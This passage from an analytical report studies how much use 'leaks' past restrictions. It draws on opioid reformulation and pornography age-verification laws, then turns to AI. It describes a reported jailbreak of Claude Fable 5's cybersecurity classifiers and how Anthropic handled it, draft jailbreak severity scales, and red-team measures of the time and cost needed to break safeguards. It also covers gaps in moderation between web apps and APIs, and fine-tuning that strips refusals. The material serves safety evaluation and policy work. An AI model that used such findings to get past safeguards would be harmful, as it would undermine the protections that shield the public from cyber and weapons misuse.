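Rough figures from the same paper show how misuse could fall so much without saving lives. About 0.15% of people who misuse prescription painkillers die of an opioid overdose in a given year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users, so someone who switches is about 3.3 times as likely to die. This ratio is the value of h_d in the accounting formula. If 100 people lose access to the pills, and 30 switch to heroin while the other 70 quit drugs entirely, the expected number of deaths stays the same.

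#### Doubts about the size of the effect

Some researchers doubt that the new pill caused most of the rise in heroin deaths. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, a qualitative study of drug users, describes the causal research as limited and mixed, and cites work that dates the move to heroin before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that heroin deaths began rising slowly in 2007, but a slow rise doesn't explain the sharp break in the trend in 2010.

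Florida is another complication because, around the same time, the state was closing "pill mills", clinics that prescribed and sold opioids on the spot, often to people from other states. Alpert and colleagues got a similar result when they left Florida out. Evans and colleagues estimate that the closures explain at most a quarter of the increase in heroin death rates in the states that relied on those clinics.

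The net effect on deaths is less certain than the shift to heroin. Alpert and colleagues found no change in total overdose deaths, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest change in either direction. The measure also targeted a narrow form of misuse. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, an article on Canada's debate over requiring pills that are harder to snort or inject, notes that most Canadian opioid deaths did not involve snorting or injecting medicines made for swallowing.

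#### The longer run

Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017 and found that total overdose deaths grew faster in the states that had been more exposed to the switch to a pill that was harder to misuse. A state one standard deviation above the average in earlier OxyContin misuse had about 4.7 additional overdose deaths per 100,000 people in 2017. First-time admissions for heroin treatment also rose in the more exposed states, so there was no sign of the fall in new addictions that supporters could hope would eventually reduce deaths.

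Powell and Pacula's explanation is that the new customers changed the illegal market. Suppliers met the growing demand for heroin partly by adding fentanyl, a far stronger synthetic opioid, which then spread into other drugs such as cocaine. The early studies had found that heroin deaths roughly cancelled out the opioid deaths prevented, but a few years later the balance looked much worse.

The opioid displacement rate itself is a poor guide to AI, because hardly any AI user depends on a blocked feature the way an addicted person depends on an opioid. The substitutes are also dangerous for different reasons. Heroin is more lethal than the pill it replaced, whereas an open-weight model is often somewhat weaker than the restricted one and is dangerous mainly because of the lack of monitoring.

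The delay seems more relevant. If a restriction sends a steady flow of users to unmonitored models, more people might build tools for those models and share techniques. A developer that counted displaced users only in the first month would miss such growth. The OxyContin data can't show whether this would happen with AI.

### Age checks on pornography websites

Blocked websites resemble AI services more closely, since the substitutes are online and often free. Since 2023, 25 US states have passed laws that require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, for example with identity documents. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking adults as well as minors in all but two of those states. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, kept operating without age checks. Pornhub's block relies on a visitor's internet address, so people can get around it with a virtual private network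 (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from somewhere else.

In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) studied the effect with a panel of about 550,000 computers and phones from 2022 through 2024. The owners had installed tracking software from Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, so the researchers could see which sites each device visited and for how long. Comscore ties each device to its owner's home area, so a Texan who appears to be browsing from Canada still counts as a Texan.

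Fifteen of the 25 states had restrictions early enough to study. For each, Brown and colleagues compared devices in that state with devices in states that had no block, from 16 weeks before Pornhub left to eight weeks after. Pornhub stayed in Louisiana and used an outside age-verification service, so they counted from the date the law took effect there. A national change in viewing habits would have affected both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them.

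The researchers then worked out what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular sites:

| Hours | Outcome |
|---|---|
| About 50 | Stayed on sites that never complied with the laws |
| About 30 | Continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs |
| About 10 | Moved from restricted sites to noncompliant ones |
| About 10 | Ended |

The laws therefore reduced total viewing time on these sites by about 10%. Leakage counts only restricted use, which was 50 hours here. Of those, 30 continued through workarounds and 10 through displacement, so leakage was about 80%. Both figures make the laws look weak, but the 10% is low partly because half the viewing was on sites that ignored the law, while the 80% reflects how people responded when a site did block them.

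The VPN share is an inference, because Comscore does not record whether a device is using a VPN. Brown and colleagues treated all the remaining time on restricted sites as circumvention. Some of that time could have come from people viewing Pornhub's notice about the block, devices that the researchers assigned to the wrong state, or adults who lawfully proved their age at one of the smaller compliant sites. The researchers consider these errors small. Visits to the notice should have faded as people learned about the block, but the remaining time did not, and the results held up in a sample with more accurate locations.

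The panel also misses private browsing, and 87% of its devices are desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. It includes only adults, while the laws are meant to protect children. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, which suggests that teenagers might do the same. But desktop viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, which is evidence against this.

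Displaced users mostly went to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues tracked more than 200,000 smaller adult sites and found no meaningful shift toward them. These findings only partly support Gomes's worry that restrictions push people into places where nobody is watching. Viewers moved to sites that ignored the law, but these were famous sites that many probably already knew.

#### Why searches and hours disagree

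Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied the same laws with Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is in each state. They compared each affected state with a weighted mix of states without such a law. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the largest compliant site were down 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site were up 48.1% and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%.

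Both studies found that use of the restricted site fell, with time on Pornhub down 54% in the Comscore panel. They disagree about where that use went. Lang and colleagues concluded that people adapt mainly by moving to sites without age checks, but Brown and colleagues found that three times as many hours continued through VPNs as moved to those sites.

Part of the disagreement comes from the percentages, because a 48% increase in searches for a smaller site is relative to that site's own starting level. In the Comscore data, time on XVideos rose by about a third and time on XNXX by about a fifth, but together these gains account for only about 10 of the original 100 hours.

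Search counts also do not measure how much people use a VPN or a rival site. Someone may search for a VPN once and use it for a year, or may already have one and never search. Another person may look up a rival site and leave after two minutes. Google Trends assigns searches to states by internet address, so it can miss searches by people in an affected state once they turn on a VPN.

Search data are still good for detecting that people are reacting. They are free and available almost immediately, and in the 2026 journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang and colleagues report that searches for these sites correlate strongly with actual visits. Search data are much worse for separating workarounds from displacement. The same would be true of a jump in searches for a rival chatbot after an AI restriction.

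#### How far the result carries over to AI

The 30 hours of VPN use are most relevant to regional limits. People can also use a VPN to get around a national block on an AI service, such as Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, if the company checks only internet addresses. A VPN doesn't help against a classifier that blocks a request wherever it comes from, and AI companies can also check accounts and payment details. An AI developer could therefore prevent more VPN workarounds than Pornhub did, but Brown and colleagues' data can't show how many of the 30 hours would have ended under tighter controls and how many would have moved to XVideos.

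Pornography sites are also unusually close substitutes for one another. A viewer who switches may barely notice the difference, while a programmer or would-be attacker who needs a very capable model may find the alternatives inadequate. The comparison is probably fair for simple requests that any chatbot can answer.

### What predicts leakage

The share of suppliers that comply determines how much use a restriction initially affects. Age verification left half of viewing time unaffected even before users reacted, because that viewing was on sites that didn't comply. The share of compliant suppliers may matter less for people who are blocked, because one large website can serve almost everyone who leaves the others. A downloadable AI model can likewise serve anyone with suitable hardware. Heroin supply varied more from place to place, and the new OxyContin pill worked better where heroin was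 scarce.

To switch, people have to learn about an alternative, reach it and adapt to it. A burglar might have to get to know a new neighbourhood, while a website visitor has to type another address. People can also use a workaround instead of switching. Even though XVideos and XNXX were free and open, three times as many hours continued through VPNs as moved to noncompliant sites, perhaps because people wanted the site they were used to. A developer whose users like its model may therefore see more attempts to get past a restriction than departures, at least at first. If it closes the workarounds, some of those users will leave.

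People's determination to get around a restriction differed a lot between the three cases. More than half of the interviewed burglars would not have looked for another target, about a fifth of the viewing time on restricted websites ended rather than moving elsewhere, and only 3% of the surveyed OxyContin users gave up drugs. The figures measure different things (intentions, hours and people), so only their rough order is meaningful. Still, they suggest that a restriction on AI misuse will stop casual attempts far more often than planned ones.

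A restriction can tolerate less leakage when the substitute is more dangerous, although the danger does not affect the leakage itself. A blocked AI user who goes to a well-monitored competitor probably does no more harm than before. One who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards could be closer to the heroin case, provided the model is good enough for the task.

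## Tests of whether a restricted capability stays closed

Brown and colleagues could estimate how many hours of viewing continued through VPNs. For AI models, the closest evidence on workarounds comes from testers who try to reach a blocked capability on the same model and record whether they succeed, how long it takes and what it costs. In the best-documented case, outside researchers got past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity limits within days of its launch in June 2026.

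### How Fable 5's cybersecurity limits work

The model underneath Fable 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic. The company wanted to offer the public the model's other abilities but not this one. It trained the model to decline dangerous requests, searches past traffic for patterns of misuse, and relies heavily on classifiers.

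Security work is hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts because attackers and defenders do many of the same things, such as checking code for flaws. Anthropic therefore trains the classifiers to distinguish four groups of requests. "Dual use" here means useful for both attack and defence, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
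| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
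| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs after an attack | Allow, apart from false alarms |

For flaw-finding, the line between high-risk and low-risk use depends on what other models can do. If a free model became able to find a certain kind of flaw, asking Fable 5 to find it would move from high-risk to low-risk use, even though Fable 5 had not changed. In effect, Anthropic is judging each request by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what other available models already allow.

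The blocked requests in the low-risk group belong to the safety margin of probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, it also doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

The system notifies users when a classifier blocks a request and passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Axios reported that the same handover applies to some chemistry requests and to attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. The fallback reduces harm if Opus 4.8 can't do the task, but makes little difference if it can.

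### The bypass that Amazon researchers found

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company expected somebody eventually would, and doubted that any developer could make a model fully resistant.

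Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report led to the export-control order that took Fable 5 offline.

Anthropic checked whether weaker models could do the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the method had reached a borderline behaviour and had exposed no ability unique to the stronger model. If that is right, h_d in the accounting formula is about 1 for these tasks, because an attacker refused by Fable 5 could do equally well with another model.

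The comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report. Someone might have used the same method on harder targets, where the weaker models would fail. Anthropic also doesn't explain in its post how it ran the comparison. Finding a flaw is much easier when a model is given the right few lines of code than when it is given a whole program.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and it says the few answers that still get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. But the blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws, so the classifier probably prevents very little harm for the exact tasks in the report. Its value depends on whether the method, or a similar one, could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

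The 99% figure also applies to one known method, which an attacker can vary. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. However, a hundred blocked requests from one account should be easy to notice, and Anthropic kept Fable 5 data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. The figure dates from June 2026, and two newer versions of the model have come out since, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

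#### How far outsiders confirm the account

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, which was trying to get its product back on the market. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, is less favourable to the company. CNAS attributes the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon and several other companies, and says it apparently gave them information useful for cyberattacks. CNAS also says the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

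Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and previously known, and complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence. These accounts can both be true on the main technical point, because information can help an attacker and also be available from several other models. They differ more on whether Anthropic reacted fast enough.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, provides the main outside check. Its researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats the phrase on Anthropic's authority. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order over the original safeguards less than three weeks earlier, so a favourable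 verdict on those safeguards would be a considerable concession. But without success rates or hours of effort, readers cannot judge how strong the safeguards are.

#### False alarms

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Debugging is classed as benign, so the fix led to more flags on work the restriction is meant to allow.

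Anthropic did publish a figure for biology, where retraining its classifier cut fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. The company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms or lab results now trigger far fewer fallbacks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

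Most of what the launch classifier caught in biology was therefore material that Anthropic later decided it could allow. The company defends the original block on the grounds that the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. It also checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But it gave no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can see how much convenience users gained but not whether the change reduced protection.

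### How to grade a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic could disagree so sharply over the Amazon report partly because "jailbreak" can mean anything from a minor intrusion into the safety margin to a universal method. A narrow harmful jailbreak falls between these, and an attacker who has one may need to find another for the next step of an attack.

Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June as minor. The exploit in the Amazon report is a slightly awkward fit for that category, because Anthropic lists writing exploits among the things it blocks. But its definition of a minor jailbreak allows for some ambiguous behaviour, and any of the weaker models could have written this exploit.

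These categories describe how much a jailbreak unlocks, which is only part of its severity. Anthropic therefore worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score each jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores.

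*Capability gain* measures how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or help that significantly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. *Breadth* is the number of targets or kinds of attack the same method works for. A method that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. *Ease of weaponization* measures how little effort it takes to turn a known method into a working attack. *Discoverability* measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the method. A public method gets the full score, while one that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets 0.

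Capability gain is about skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-quality exploits, but only for a very experienced prompt writer, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if one output is dangerous in itself or if no quick fix exists, but they can't lower it. But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, the lowest level. A public jailbreak that works on the first try and unlocks everything would still be rated CJS-0 if the model could do no more than its free rivals. Based on Anthropic's own comparison, the Amazon finding would also get this rating.

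Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, would get a serious rating. A model that does the same today gets zero, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Comparing a jailbreak with what other tools can already do is a sensible way to decide which report to deal with first. But the baseline rises as those tools improve, so the comparison can miss a gradual rise in total risk. The result also depends on who judges the other tools. A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding that its rivals' models are just as capable.

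Anthropic called its version an early draft. By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had also made a proposal. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four criteria. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the Forum's proposal to CVSS, the usual scale for rating software vulnerabilities.

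A scale is useful only if the findings reach someone who can act on them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers must give outside researchers effective ways to report problems. Anthropic opened a reporting channel for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws.

### How much effort it takes to get through

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. For certain kinds of malicious request, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations.

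Testers have also bypassed more recent safeguards within hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks, had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. According to Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, AISI also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks kept working over long agentic tasks and did not appear to weaken the model's hacking ability. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

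Developers have concentrated their safeguards on the requests they fear most. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says the testing team needed only about ten minutes to jailbreak models for some harmful requests outside those areas, a small fraction of the time needed inside them. The time also varied between developers, from about 30 minutes for some of the latest models to about five hours for others.

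Six hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for what Commey calls an opportunistic attacker, but almost none for a state agency. The six hours also cover only the first break. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others need only a copy of it, which is why discoverability belongs on the severity scale. The developer then has to learn about the method and block it before it spreads.

The safety research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, which implies that the cheapest model to jailbreak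 cost less than about $140.

GPT-5.6 did well in FAR.AI's test and badly in AISI's. One likely reason is that AISI attacked it before launch, when OpenAI had not yet fixed the jailbreaks AISI found. Another is that a few hours of work by very good specialists may be more effective than $14,000 of attempts by others. A good result therefore shows only that a model resisted a particular team with a particular budget. AI Frontiers reported in August that a universal jailbreak had since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

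The spread between developers matters for displacement because a person who can't break Fable 5 could try one of the cheaper models for perhaps a hundredth of the cost, if that model is good enough for the task. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) found a similar spread using 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The best two closed models gave a prohibited answer less than 1% of the time, every other closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the leading open-weight model reached 44%.

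Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against newer models. In November 2026, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. They aren't really independent, because an attack that has failed ten times will probably fail again, and the developer may also close the account. Still, a low success rate per attempt can be only a modest obstacle to someone willing to keep trying for a few hours.

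### Web apps, APIs and fine-tuning

These tests provide little evidence of whether a limit holds on every interface. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the web apps of Gemini and ChatGPT with the APIs for the same models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They wrote 100 sensitive statements and questions, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, and sexuality and gender, plus 20 on other topics such as violence and drugs. During one week in October 2025, they submitted each one to both interfaces of both models and collected 400 answers.

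Two of the researchers, working together, then judged which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning the model had withheld or softened more. The AI models GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same pairs. The table gives the number of pairs out of 100 in which each judge found a difference.

| Judge | Gemini: web app stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: web app stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
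|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web apps are consistently more restrictive, and every comparison leans that way, but the size of the effect depends almost entirely on the judge. The human judges saw no difference in 90 of the Gemini pairs and 96 of the ChatGPT pairs, and the few differences they saw could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o split 18 to 9 on the Gemini pairs, which would happen about one time in eight if the interfaces were equally strict. Only Haiku found a large gap, and it agreed with the humans on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

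The researchers also used a classifier that labelled each answer separately as moderated or not. Overall, it labelled 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers as moderated, which seems to support the conclusion, but the web app was stricter only for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's web app was far stricter than its API (86% against 26%), while Gemini's API was stricter than its web app (89% against 78%).

Lipphardt and colleagues collected one answer per question on each interface. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some of the differences between interfaces may be random. They also had no harmless questions for comparison, as they acknowledge. Many of their questions, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square, concern lawful information that a restriction on dangerous capabilities wouldn't cover. The study is decent evidence that ChatGPT's app was more cautious on sensitive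 topics in late 2025, but much weaker evidence that blocked users can get dangerous help from an API.

Studies of other behaviour confirm that interfaces differ, but they disagree on the direction. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared APIs with chat apps for seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families on nine benchmarks. The APIs were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate and gave the same answer on a repeated test slightly more often. A user who moves to the API may therefore get a somewhat more capable model as well as different moderation.

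*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o through the API as through the chat app. With GPT-5, the chat app produced more harmful behaviour than the API, but the gap was much smaller. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found more flattery and excessive agreement in the web app for three of four models.

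The gap can also open while the model's name stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the same model identifier still scored 75 through the API, but its web score had fallen to an average of 5.5. A developer or auditor who tested one interface in the first round and assumed the other would keep matching it would have been wrong by the second.

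For a partial restriction, the practical consequence is that the developer has to test each interface separately and repeat the tests after updates.

Fine-tuning needs its own checks because it can remove a model's refusals, as Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report*. Providers that host fine-tuning can screen the customer's training data, test the finished model before the customer can use it, and keep running their classifiers on its traffic. The classifiers are separate systems, so training the model to stop refusing does not turn them off.

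## What users did when ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5 were withdrawn

The best data on what ordinary people do after losing an AI tool come from two sudden withdrawals. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, and a US government order took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days in June 2026.

ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5 were both fully withdrawn, so these cases provide only limited evidence about partial restrictions. Nearly everyone affected was harmless, so the data provide very little evidence about determined attackers. A full withdrawal should also drive away more ordinary users than a partial restriction would, because someone who loses one feature can keep using the product for everything else. Fable 5's users also couldn't prompt their way around the restriction, because the developer had switched the model off, so they could only move to something else or stop.

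Both withdrawals were only partial for users. Italians lost ChatGPT but could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also relies on OpenAI's technology. When Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, was suspended, its users still had the other Claude models in the same apps and on the same subscriptions. For them the suspension worked much like a cap on capability, which makes it the more useful case for this report.

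### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns, and the service returned to Italy at the end of the month.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), written while Italy's ChatGPT ban was still in force, measured the ban's effect on programmers. It used public records from GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, on more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days, relative to Austria and France over the same days, then recovered.

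The 50% fall applies only to "releases", finished versions of a program that other people can install, and only to users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day 2.4% of those users published a release, and the ban lowered that figure by 1.2 percentage points. With roughly 960 such users in Italy, that comes to about two dozen fewer releases over the two days. Total activity on GitHub did not fall significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

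Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed this to people spending those two days looking for a way around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on Google's relative scale of 0 to 100, than would be expected from the pattern in other EU countries. The difference faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, barely changed overall, but use of Tor "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 9%.

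Some Italians clearly tried workarounds. How many succeeded is unknown, because the researchers had no daily data on VPN use, and searches are as poor a guide here as they were for the age checks on adult websites. Searches would fade within days whether people had found a working VPN or given up. The Tor figure measures actual use, but few people use Tor, so a 9% increase may not be many people.

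#### What the later version changed

A year later the same researchers replaced the study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on each side of the ban instead of two. Releases were no longer a separate main outcome, and the 50% fall no longer appeared. The new study found no significant overall effect of the ban on how much Italian programmers produced.

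Newer and experienced users responded differently, which the averages don't show. Users with newer accounts became about 8 to 9% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. After correction for the number of tests run, only the increase in accepted changes is well supported. Experienced users closed slightly fewer issues (reported bugs and requests) but otherwise carried on as before.

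Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners did better without ChatGPT because it made mistakes, which beginners are the least able to notice. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They also allow that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. Both explanations concern ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, and neither carries over well to the coding agents of 2026.

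The new version keeps the results on VPN searches and Tor, which are still evidence of attempted workarounds. It supersedes the earlier result that the ban cut output by 50%, so that figure no longer stands as evidence of the ban's effect.

Output is not a very good measure of leakage. The average would be unchanged if every Italian programmer had used a VPN, if they had all moved to Copilot, or if ChatGPT had made little difference to their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that Copilot was unaffected and that Claude and Bard, both launched a few weeks earlier, were still accessible, but they have no data on who switched. They add that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices, so people probably used them mostly at home.

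### How an order about foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the public for three days when the government ordered export controls. The government was responding to the bypass that Amazon researchers had found.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and Mythos 5 for selected partners |
| June 12 | The order arrives at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and Anthropic disables both models |
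| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns, with new limits on use |

The order was a partial restriction. It required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Blocking by country would have cut off Americans abroad and missed foreign nationals in the United States, and an internet address or a credit card doesn't show a user's nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no time to build one, since the order took effect immediately. Switching the models off for all customers was the only way to be sure of complying.

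A developer can restrict a group only if it can tell who belongs to it. Anthropic knew which organisations used Mythos 5, and some of them regained access several days before the public did. It knew Fable 5 users only by their accounts. The same problem would arise with any restriction based on information developers don't normally record, such as a user's profession or criminal history. Unless the developer starts collecting identity documents, it has to choose between a restriction that many people can get around and one that covers everybody.

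### What Fable 5's users switched to

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to test whether a better model helps programmers finish more work. It followed the same people before, during and after the suspension, and in most cases its data included which Claude model they had used, though the study wasn't about displacement.

The data are GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that someone reviews and may merge. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model that helped write the change. Hua found 297 developers who had opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 during its first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8, the next-best Claude model, and were never seen using Fable 5.

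The 297 users had to stop using Fable 5 when it was suspended, and they did so within a day. In the three days it was available before the suspension, 82.3% of their Claude-labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% named Fable 5 and 74.6% named Opus 4.8. In the two weeks after Fable 5 came back, only 26.9% named it.

Going back to Opus 4.8 was very easy for the developers because they kept their tool, account and settings. They had also had access to Fable 5 for only three days, which left little time to build anything around it, and many had probably been using Opus 4.8 the week before. Users who had spent a year with a model might behave quite differently.

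#### Moves to competitors

Hua counted only pull requests with a Claude label, so the 74.6% leaves out developers who switched to an OpenAI model during the suspension. It therefore doesn't measure the share of users who stayed with Anthropic. If half of the 297 had left for a rival, the remaining half could still have produced the same figure.

Hua also collected everything these developers opened, with or without a label, which gives some idea of how much is missing.

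| Period | Named Fable 5 (share of Claude-labelled pull requests) | Had any Claude label (share of all pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Available, June 9 to 12 | 82.3% | 16.5% |
| Suspended, June 15 to 30 | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| Restored, July 2 to 15 | 26.9% | 8.1% |

During the two-week suspension, 6.7% of the pull requests these people opened had a Claude label, and 74.6% of those named Opus 4.8. About 5% of all their pull requests were therefore labelled as Opus 4.8's work. For the unlabelled 93%, Hua can't tell whether the developer used Claude with the label turned off, used a rival's model, or wrote the code by hand.

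The developers' share of use going to Claude fell from 16.5% during the three launch days to 6.7%, its usual level before Fable 5 came out. This is weak evidence against a mass move to competitors, at least compared with early June. The comparison would miss people who had been about to use Claude much more and took that extra work elsewhere.

#### Whether the substitute was good enough

Hua's main question was whether developers got less done without Fable 5. The measure was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days, and the method was a difference-in-differences model:

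merged = developer + day + β0·P0 + β1·P1 + β3·P3 + error.

The developer term removes lasting differences between people, and the day term removes whatever changed for everyone on a given date. P0, P1 and P3 apply only to the 297 Fable 5 users and stand for the weeks before the release, the three days of availability, and the two weeks after the return. The suspension is the baseline, so each β is how far the merge rate of Fable 5 users differed from its level during the suspension, beyond any change among the controls. The effect of having Fable 5 is then the average of the two periods with access,

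(β1 + β3) / 2.

The difference was 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. As a check, Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before the release, when nobody had Fable 5 either, and again found no significant difference (β0 = −2.6, interval −6.2 to +1.1). The developers didn't slow down either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day each before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

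Fable 5 scores 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test made of coding tasks from real projects, and Opus 4.8 scores 69.2%. Hua suggests that this gap didn't show up in the results because developers mostly give agents tasks the older model can already handle. The merge rate also changed little after developers moved to a newer model in five ordinary upgrades during 2026 (−0.9 points, −1.9 to +0.2).

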